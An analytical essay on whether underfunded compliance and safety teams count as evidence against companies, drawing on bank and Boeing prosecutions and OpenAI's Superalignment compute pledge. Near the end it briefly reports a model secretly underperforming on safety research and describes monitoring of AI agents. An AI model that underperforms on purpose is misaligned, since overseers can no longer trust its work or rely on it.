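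The department kept to the freeze by merging jobs and leaving vacancies open, even at the top. When its director left in 2007, the bank's head of compliance took over the role and kept all her other duties. The top compliance officer for North America left soon afterwards. The head of compliance for the whole HSBC group objected, but executives gave that job to the region's general counsel, who also kept her existing one. Two senior executives later confirmed that the main reason was to save money.

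An internal review in March 2008 found that four employees were handling 13,000 to 15,000 alerts about suspicious wire transfers a month. If they worked 21 eight-hour days and did nothing else, each had about three minutes per alert. By the time of the settlement, the bank had about 430 people on the same task. Four people were plainly too few, although the increase overstates the earlier shortfall because a bank that monitors more transactions also gets more alerts.

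The department's employees noted that managers discouraged requests for more resources, and the employees eventually stopped asking. Prosecutors now ask about refused requests, but a company with no refusals on file may have funded its compliance staff well or may have taught them that asking was pointless. Prosecutors can't tell which from the budget files alone and would have to interview the staff.

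HSBC signed a deferred prosecution agreement, forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Breuer, then head of the Criminal Division, noted that the bank had replaced almost all of its senior management and taken back deferred bonuses from some of its most senior U.S. compliance officers.

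HSBC's understaffing, like TD Bank's, was part of the crime, and the statement of facts lists it among four main failures. But HSBC also faced charges over about $660 million in transactions for customers in Iran, Cuba and other countries under U.S. sanctions. Its affiliates had removed the names of those countries from payment messages, which was unrelated to the shortage of compliance staff.

HSBC avoided a conviction despite its understaffing. In the agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice cited the bank's acceptance of responsibility and its extensive remedial work. Officials also considered the damage a prosecution might do to others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*, which quotes Breuer as saying, "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down." TD Bank had underfunded its program in much the same way and had to plead guilty.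 Judging by these two cases, an underfunded compliance function makes charges against a bank more likely but doesn't reliably predict the kind of settlement the bank will get.

### Boeing

Boeing is a closer match for an AI company, because it had many engineers working on safety and prosecutors charged it with deceiving a regulator. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Two Boeing technical pilots had misled the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need.

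Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive, that few employees took part and that senior management did not facilitate it. They did not require an independent monitor.

There was evidence that Boeing's safety staff lacked independence. The FAA lets some Boeing engineers certify parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal survey, cited in the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, 39 percent of the responding engineers in this role perceived undue pressure. The survey seems to have had little effect on the 2021 charge, which concerned two pilots' deception of the FAA. Prosecutors could prove that deception without showing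 that anyone had pressured the engineers.

In the agreement, prosecutors credited Boeing with remedial work that included creating a board committee on aerospace safety and a new safety organization. They also noted that its engineers now reported through the chief engineer instead of to the business units. So a change in the reporting line of safety engineers has already counted in a company's favor, even in a fraud case. However, a panel of experts convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that although Boeing had made its certification engineers more independent, managers could still retaliate against them through their pay and furlough rankings.

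In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, accept a monitor and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety over three years. Federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, mainly because of how the monitor would be chosen and supervised. In May 2025, the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement that kept the $455 million commitment but replaced the monitor with an outside consultant. O'Connor dismissed the case that November.

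The quality of the compliance program mattered more in the second stage of the case than in the first, because prosecutors based the alleged breach on weaknesses in it. The accident probably mattered too, and it is hard to say whether prosecutors would have declared a breach over the same weaknesses without it.

In March 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the pilots and the only person prosecutors charged. The company had already admitted that he deceived the FAA.

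### Morgan Stanley

In April 2012, Garth Peterson, a managing director in Morgan Stanley's real estate business in China, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal accounting controls. He had arranged for himself, a Chinese official and a lawyer to buy a stake in a Shanghai building from Morgan Stanley, and told the bank that the buyer was a state-owned company. The Justice Department took no action against Morgan Stanley.

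The department rarely explains a declination in such detail. Prosecutors noted that the bank had trained employees in Asia on anti-corruption rules 54 times between 2002 and 2008. It had trained Peterson seven times and reminded him of the law at least 35 times. Compliance staff monitored transactions and audited selected employees and business units. The bank had more than 500 compliance officers and a compliance department with direct lines to the board.

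Morgan Stanley had also reported the matter voluntarily and cooperated, and Peterson had deceived the bank for personal profit, which made it partly a victim. Many prosecutors would have been lenient with a company in that position even with an ordinary compliance department. The compliance program probably helped, but one case isn't enough to tell how much.

The training figures measure the bank's effort. The 35 reminders didn't stop Peterson from committing the crime, but they made it very hard for him to claim that he didn't know the rules, and easier for the bank to argue that he, and not the bank, was responsible.

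### What statistical studies have found

Case documents describe companies that prosecutors chose to investigate. Researchers have also studied larger groups of companies, most of which were never charged, to see whether those with stronger control functions have better outcomes.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large U.S. bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index included whether the chief risk officer was an executive officer and among the five best-paid people, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis.

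The index covers much the same ground as the ECCP's heading on seniority and stature, so the study is some of the better evidence that the qualities prosecutors ask about matter. But it measured financial risk, and a bank can take big risks legally. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each year's index with later outcomes, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but a cautious board might still both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans.

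In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015), Matthew Ege used confidential survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, to score companies' internal audit departments on their competence and independence from management. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have a case of misconduct by senior managers, even after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor.

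This result is more relevant to a prosecutor's question. Its main limitation is that researchers only know about misconduct that someone discovered. Good auditors may expose more misconduct as well as prevent it, and poor auditors may miss misconduct that never comes to light. Both would make the true preventive effect larger than the measured one. On the other hand, honest managers may be more willing to pay for good auditors, which would make the measured effect too large.

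*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) uses more than a million internal reports from over 900 publicly traded U.S. companies, obtained from a company that runs hotlines for employers. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements in later years. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent less in settlements over three years.

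These results suggest that a large number of internal complaints is a good sign about a company. Employees may report more where they trust managers to act, and managers can fix a problem before it reaches a court. A company with few complaints may have employees like HSBC's, who had given up. All the companies were customers of one hotline provider, though, so they may differ from those that never bought such a system. The finding also doesn't show that a company whose staff complain in public is healthy, since people often go public after internal channels have failed.

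Little research exists on turnover among compliance staff, and none of these three studies measured it. Turnover is especially hard to interpret in small teams. Suppose 15 percent of a company's employees leave in a typical year. In a team of ten, the chance that three or more leave in a given year is then about 18 percent, even if nothing is wrong and each person decides independently. Real departures are less independent, because people follow a respected manager who leaves. A prosecutor who finds that 30 percent of a small team left in a year therefore has a reason to interview the people who left, but does not yet have much evidence.

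These studies are also about averages. They make it more plausible that weakening a control function raises the risk of trouble, but they can't show that it caused a particular crime. Prosecutors need a specific link to show that, such as TD Bank's cancellation of a monitoring project that would have covered the kind of transaction criminals used.

### How often courts have rewarded a program

The Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), counted 11 reductions for effective compliance programs among the 4,946 organizations sentenced since fiscal 1992. That share may understate how much compliance programs matter, because the fine calculation applied to only 2,421 of the organizations, or 49 percent.

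The same review found that 398 organizations had some kind of compliance program. About one in 36 of them got the reduction, although some had committed offenses to which the calculation doesn't apply. This is lower than the one in twenty implied by the review's percentages, which have different bases.

Of the 11 organizations, six had fewer than 50 employees and ten were private. Seven had also gained points because someone with authority took part in the offense or tolerated it, so such involvement did not always rule out the reduction. None had reported its crime to the authorities. The Commission couldn't determine what was good about their programs because the court reports it relied on don't describe the programs in detail.

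Later data from the U.S. Sentencing Commission show little change. No organization received the reduction in fiscal 2022 (*Organizational Offenders*), one did in 2023 (*Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*), and none did in 2024. In 2025, one of the 36 organizations to which the fine calculation applied received it (*Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*).

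| Fiscal years | Organizations sentenced | Reductions for an effective program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992–2021 | 4,946 | 11 |
| 2022 | 99 | 0 |
| 2023 | 113 | 1 |
| 2024 | 80 | 0 |
| 2025 | 110 | 1 |
| Total | 5,348 | 13 |

Compliance programs have become more common among sentenced organizations, but reductions have remained just as rare. According to Grilli and colleagues, fewer than 20 percent of sentenced organizations had a program in any year before fiscal 2018, but 58 percent did in 2021.

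The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts only organizations convicted of a federal offense, so these figures don't measure how much a compliance program affects the decision to charge a company. According to a footnote in *Sentenced Organizations*, the Commission collects no data on deferred or non-prosecution agreements, which is why HSBC and Boeing are missing from the count. Morgan Stanley, the best-known example of a company rewarded for its program, is missing because prosecutors never charged it.

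Companies of that size seldom appear in the data. About 70 percent of the organizations sentenced in the first thirty years had fewer than 50 employees. According to a commentary on JD Supra, most large global companies settle through deferred or non-prosecution agreements, and there are 20 to 30 deferred prosecution agreements a year.

The number of sentence reductions granted for compliance programs reveals little about how much those programs help companies. Suppose 200 companies commit similar crimes, and 100 of them have good compliance programs. Prosecutors convict 60 of the companies without a good program and 5 of those with one. Four of those five lose the sentence reduction because an executive was involved. The sentencing data would then show one reduction among 65 convicted companies, even though a good program cut the risk of conviction from 60 percent to 5 percent.

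Now suppose that programs make no difference to prosecutors, and that only three of the 200 companies have good ones. If prosecutors convict 65 companies, those will include about one of the three. The sentencing data would look the same as before. To tell these situations apart, researchers would need data on the companies that prosecutors investigated and let go, which the Justice Department rarely publishes.

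### The criticism that prosecutors reward appearances

Some legal scholars think compliance programs count for too much. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that courts and prosecutors can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct, a hotline and a training course, but not whether it means to obey the law. Companies can copy these visible features without changing how they do business. If the law rewards those features, it punishes guilty companies too lightly, and society pays for programs that don't prevent crime. Krawiec added that lawyers and compliance consultants gain from this arrangement and have helped to shape it.

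William Laufer made a related argument in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999), comparing compliance to insurance. A company buys enough of it to shift the blame for a crime onto individual employees, and its managers may then take less care, as an insured driver might. The Morgan Stanley case partly fits this account. Peterson went to prison for nine months, and the bank's records of training him helped the bank, but nothing in the case suggests that its managers became careless.

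One reply is that giving companies no credit for compliance would be worse. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company that monitors its employees will find more crimes, which the government may then learn about and punish the company for. Without credit for monitoring, the company may be better off not looking. Her argument supports some reward for real compliance work, but it doesn't explain how a prosecutor can tell which work is real.

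Prosecutors have tried to get better at assessing companies' compliance programs. In 2015 the Justice Department hired Hui Chen, a former prosecutor and corporate compliance officer, to help, and that work led to the first version of its Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs (ECCP). Later versions have put more weight on resources, data and results. In the TD Bank case, for example, prosecutors looked beyond the bank's policies and qualified officer and examined the dollar thresholds in individual software rules.

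Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law for *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009). They found that formal systems only partly explained how well companies managed compliance in practice. Managers' values and oversight and the company's resources also mattered. This supports Krawiec's doubts about formal features and the department's decision to ask about money and management. However, the companies described their own practices, and those with cosmetic programs had reason to overstate how good they were.

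The disagreement is about whether prosecutors can tell a real compliance program from a good imitation. Published cases can't settle it because they show only the imitations that prosecutors caught. In the TD Bank case, prosecutors had the bank's internal messages, a guilty plea and more than a decade of criticism from regulators. A prosecutor who is deciding whether to drop a case may have only the company's own presentation. Krawiec's criticism is therefore strongest for decisions not to charge, which benefit companies most.

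### How far these cases apply to AI companies

In the bank cases, an inadequate compliance program was itself the crime, which is the main obstacle to using them as precedents. A flat safety budget at an AI company would not be an offense on its own, so prosecutors would have to prove another crime, such as fraud, and then show why the budget was relevant. Boeing is the better precedent because it admitted deceiving a regulator about a safety feature, and prosecutors did not need to show that it had too few safety engineers.

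The methods of proof are easier to apply to AI companies. TD Bank's budget looked bad because profits were rising and the business was taking on new risks. A prosecutor could compare an AI company's safety spending with the growth of its models and user base. Spending that rises every year could still look inadequate if the rest of the company grows ten times as fast. But the company could answer that safety work doesn't need to grow in proportion to revenue, and the prosecutor would have no accepted ratio to cite in reply.

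Workload figures would be useful evidence for teams that police misuse. If four people had to review 15,000 flagged conversations a month, a jury would understand the problem as readily as it would at a bank. Unfinished alignment research can't be counted in the same way. A prosecutor could show that a research team got less compute than it asked for, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did, but would struggle to show what the team would have found with the rest.

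Banks also have outside benchmarks. TD Bank's consultants could say that one kind of testing took twice as long as the industry average, and HSBC's internal review compared its program with those of other banks. Regulators had inspected both banks for years and had warned them in writing, so executives could not plausibly claim to have missed the warnings. AI safety teams are newer and do less standardized work, and no U.S. agency examines them the way bank regulators examine a compliance department. Prosecutors of an AI company would therefore depend more on the company's own documents and on what its safety staff told its executives.

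The head of a safety team could be implicated in such a case or become a witness for the prosecution. At TD Bank, the two most senior anti-money-laundering officials proposed or accepted cuts and took credit for them, and prosecutors used this as evidence that management knew about the problem. It would likewise hurt an AI company's defense if its head of safety had privately acknowledged that the team was too small while assuring the board that it had everything it needed. If the head of safety had instead asked for more people in writing and resigned when refused, prosecutors would want that person as a witness.

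## OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge and the figures on safety spending since

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example of an AI safety team that asked for resources and reportedly did not get them. In July 2023 the company publicly promised to devote a fifth of certain computing capacity to the problem the team worked on. Ten months later, people familiar with the team told a journalist that it had received far less and that executives had turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI worded the promise loosely and people have since repeated it in several versions.

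### What OpenAI promised

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the team, states the pledge twice. The opening commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. A later passage says the company will spend it "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment, meaning alignment research for AI systems much smarter than people.

The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, however much it bought afterwards. OpenAI did not define "secured", which could mean only chips already running or could include capacity under contract. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so the deadline has not passed, and the announcement contains no schedule for the years in between.

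The pledge is less clear about who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The natural reading is that the 20 percent was for superintelligence alignment, that most of it would go to the new team, and that ordinary safety work would continue on a separate budget.

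People soon shortened the pledge by dropping the words "secured to date". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A reader could easily take this to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever use.

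OpenAI also explained in the announcement why the team would need so much compute. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that system's work, so most of the computing would come late. This helps OpenAI a little by giving a technical reason for spending less in the first year than in the fourth.

### What the team reportedly received

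About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The report appeared on May 21, 2024, days after both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

According to these sources, the team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to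 control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

One source also said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. This matters because it comes from the side that was complaining. If the team itself did not know how much computing power OpenAI had promised it, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that executives knew they were falling short.

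The sources disagreed about when the shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the company soon rehired. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The timing could matter in a fraud case, because prosecutors must show that the speaker did not mean to keep the promise when making it. Refusals in the first weeks would be some evidence of that, while refusals that began four months later, after Altman's firing, would suggest that executives had changed their minds.

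The sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. The fear was reasonable, since under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticized the company could lose their equity. But readers cannot tell how many of the six worked on the team, or whether any saw the company's full compute budget. People who lost an internal competition for chips may also remember it as more one-sided than it was.

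Leike spoke under his own name and more mildly, posting that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He and Sutskever are credited with writing the announcement, so he presumably knew what the pledge was supposed to mean. But in the posts Kahn quotes, he does not accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already answered Leike in a post that thanked him and promised to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That would be a reason to move compute from Superalignment to other safety teams, though they did not say they had done so.

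Other outlets repeated the story, which can make it look better supported than it is. Quartz, for example, retold Fortune's account and added only that OpenAI had not immediately answered Quartz's request for comment.

According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. The magazine had memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes can't be the source of this figure, because he left OpenAI in 2020, before the pledge.

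The New Yorker's figure is consistent with Fortune's account, but the two may share sources, so they may not be fully independent. The amount of computing the percentage represents also depends on the total it is measured against. One to 2 percent of what OpenAI had secured in July 2023 is less than 1 to 2 percent of what it was running the following spring. The age of the hardware matters too if the percentage counts chips. If the safety team had old chips and the rest of the company had new ones that did three times the work, 2 percent of the chips would provide only about 0.7 percent of the capacity.

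When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither remark addresses the 1 to 2 percent figure.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the pledge to Congress. In a letter of July 22, 2024, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They cited the announcement and the Fortune report, but their paraphrase made the promise larger by leaving out "secured to date" and easier to fulfill by replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety.

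Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment. He restored the limit on the amount, describing it as at least 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured". But he kept the senators' broader purpose, writing that the pledge had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". Altman then posted that the company was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported. His version, like the senators', had no date limit.

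| Version | Share of what | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | The computing resources | Safety efforts across the company |

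Kwon was partly right. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge was never to one team alone. But those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had described its work on current models as separate, so it is hard to see how that work could later count toward the 20 percent.

Kwon's reply did not establish how much compute OpenAI had delivered. The senators had asked for the percentage of compute that went to safety research only if OpenAI did not plan to honor the pledge, so Kwon did not have to give a number once he said that it did. They had also asked what steps the company was taking, and his assurance that it upheld the commitment barely answered that question.

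The letter is an official statement by a named executive, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's position than an anonymous quote. Its legal force is limited because the federal false statements statute covers congressional inquiries conducted under the authority of a committee or similar body, and an inquiry by five senators writing on their own behalf probably doesn't qualify.

### The pledge in numbers

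Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in 2023, where a unit is a fixed amount of processing work, and its capacity over the four years of the pledge was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, for a total of 1,500.

On the narrowest reading, OpenAI owed a fifth of the original 100 units, spread over four years. That is 20 units, or 1.3 percent of its total capacity over the four years. On the broadest reading, it owed a fifth of each year's capacity, which is 20, 40, 80 and 160 units, for a total of 300, or 15 times as much.

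An intermediate reading is also possible. Compute is usually a set of machines that keep running, so "20% of the compute we've secured" could mean setting aside a fifth of the 2023 machines for the whole period. That would provide 20 units every year, or 80 in total, which is 5.3 percent of the 1,500. The wording seems to fit this reading at least as well as the narrowest one, because dedicating part of a resource for four years normally means making it available for all four.

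Annual doubling is, if anything, a cautious assumption about the growth of OpenAI's computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both its share and the world total were smaller a year earlier. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed the company's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. None of those purchases would increase what OpenAI owed under the pledge's 2023 wording. If capacity tripled every year, the narrowest reading of the pledge would require only 0.5 percent of the total.

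So a low share does not by itself prove a breach. The Superalignment team existed for about ten of the 48 months before OpenAI disbanded it. On the narrowest reading, an even pace would have given it about 4 of its 20 units in that time. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the company's capacity in that first year, the team got less than 2, but OpenAI never promised an even pace. It could have supplied 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 in the fourth, when those 14 would be less than 2 percent of its capacity. On the middle reading, the team should have had about 17 units in ten months, and supplying only 2 would be very hard to defend.

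Kwon's version makes the promise even easier to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored, a figure unrelated to the pledge's 20 percent. If monitoring counts as a safety effort, monitoring 100 of the 800 units in the fourth year would use about 20 units. That alone would fulfill the narrowest version of the pledge, even if OpenAI ran no experiments on superintelligence alignment.

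### Why the refusals are harder to explain

The wording of the pledge could innocently explain a low share, but not refused requests. If OpenAI meant to deliver 20 units by 2027, every early request it approved would have counted toward a total it had to reach anyway. Refusing made sense if the company preferred to deliver them later, when the same 20 units would be a much smaller part of its capacity, or if it didn't intend to deliver them at all.

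Providing the rest of the computing power later would have been legal, and perhaps sensible for a company short of chips. But one would then expect OpenAI to have had a plan for delivering it and to have told the team's two leaders. Fortune's sources instead described a team that did not know how much it would get or when.

The delay also harms the research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. Under the baseline assumptions, safety compute taken from customers is best used early, because what researchers learn makes everything that follows less dangerous. If an all-out race would have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, this policy lowers the chance to 51 percent. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from any company's records,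 so they would prove nothing about OpenAI, but they illustrate why 20 units in the fourth year may be worth less than 20 units spread over four years.

The same model weakens one possible excuse, that no company could sensibly promise a fixed share before knowing what the research would need. Among the fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing before the safety technology was known had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

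OpenAI could offer other explanations for refusing Superalignment's flex requests. Chips were scarce throughout the industry in 2023 and 2024, and executives may have refused everyone. Comparing refusal rates would test this. If executives rejected 75 percent of Superalignment's requests and 70 percent of those from other research teams, the refusals would be evidence of little more than a shortage, but if the rate for other teams was only 20 percent, the company would need a better reason. Fortune's report contains no figures for other teams. Executives may also have judged particular experiments to be weak, or given the chips to a different safety team. Either would be a legitimate reason if someone recorded it at the time.

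### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute.

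The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it would be a lower share of Anthropic's total compute, which also covers running models for customers. If research took half of the total, safety work would be 3 percent of it. A single week may also be unusual, since one large training run can reduce the share left for everything else. Anthropic also decided which jobs to count as safety.

The company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure its overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is a fair point, since an experiment that looks inside a small model for signs of deception may take a few chips and months of a researcher's time. But it is a weaker defense when a team's plan depended on vast compute, as Superalignment's did.

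Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, but it is uncertain how much the public would learn as a result. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

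OpenAI's recent figures do not measure the same thing as its 20 percent computing pledge. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the compute for monitoring at 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models. This ratio varies a lot from one kind of work to another. The document also reports that in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It gives no figure for alignment research, though OpenAI wrote that it was investing in this research "aggressively".

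A delayed training run costs money that doesn't appear in any safety budget, so a count of chips assigned to safety teams would understate what OpenAI gave up that summer. The company also reported moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems ahead of other projects. Company records confirming this would be evidence that safety staff had priority for a scarce resource in 2026, even if they did not in 2023 and 2024.

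Securities filings are stronger evidence than blog posts because companies and their officers can be prosecuted for lying in them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. However, U.S. accounting rules require companies to disclose only their total research and development costs, not how much of that went to safety. For 2024, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $49 billion in research and development costs, and Meta about $44 billion. Those totals include work on phones, self-driving cars and virtual reality headsets, so they don't show how much either company spends on AI safety.

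Company figures for "safety" can also include work other than AI safety. In 2021, Meta announced that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on them since 2016. Most of that work concerned harmful posts and fake accounts on its social networks, so a lawyer who cited the figures as a measure of Meta's AI safety work would greatly overstate it.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Like spending figures, these growth rates mean little without a comparable figure for the rest of the company.

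For xAI, a smaller and younger company, even the figure for total compute is an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It does not separate safety work from other work.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Figure | Who produced it | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
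| 20 percent | OpenAI, 2023 | Promised share of compute secured by July 2023 |
| 1 to 2 percent | The New Yorker, via Tech Brew | Compute the Superalignment team received |
| 6 percent | Anthropic, 2026 | Safety work's share of research compute in one week |
| About 20 percent | OpenAI, 2026 | Compute for monitoring, relative to the inference it covers |

Even a single company can truthfully report several different shares. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In its made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for research that does not advance capabilities, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous use. Another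 7 percent is idle.

This company spends 4 percent of its compute on safety if all its research outside capabilities counts as safety research. The same work takes about 6 percent of research compute, which is the measure Anthropic reports. If the classifiers are included, safety takes 8 percent of all compute. All three figures would be accurate, so the company could report whichever suited its audience.

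The line between safety and capabilities work is disputed. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a standard definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their work. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. That bias is sensible in a rule meant to slow AI development, but a criminal court has to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor, so a prosecutor could not simply borrow their definition to show that a company had exaggerated its safety spending.

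Counting people avoids some of these problems, but a prosecutor who looked only at staff numbers would have missed most of what OpenAI had promised. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023, and a team of 25 would have been about 3 percent of them. The same team was supposed to be the main user of 20 percent of the company's compute as of July 2023.

Staff numbers are also a less complete measure of safety research than they were in 2023, because AI agents now do part of it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues showed this in August 2026, though OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had secretly underperformed on some of this research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" about 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1 percent in February 2026. Claude itself did the rating,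 which is a reason for some caution, and the figure covers all AI research and development, not just safety work.

A safety team that shrinks from 40 people to 30 may well do more research than before if AI agents take over much of the coding, while a team that keeps all 40 but loses its compute may do much less. A prosecutor would therefore want to know how much compute each researcher had, and whether enough people were left to check the agents' work.

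Some of Anthropic's oversight figures nearly answer the second question. Its systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. The human workload looks manageable next to that of HSBC's four alert reviewers, but only because software screens out the other 99,950 or so. Whether reviewing 50 is enough depends on how often the software is wrong.

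### What the sources could answer for a prosecutor

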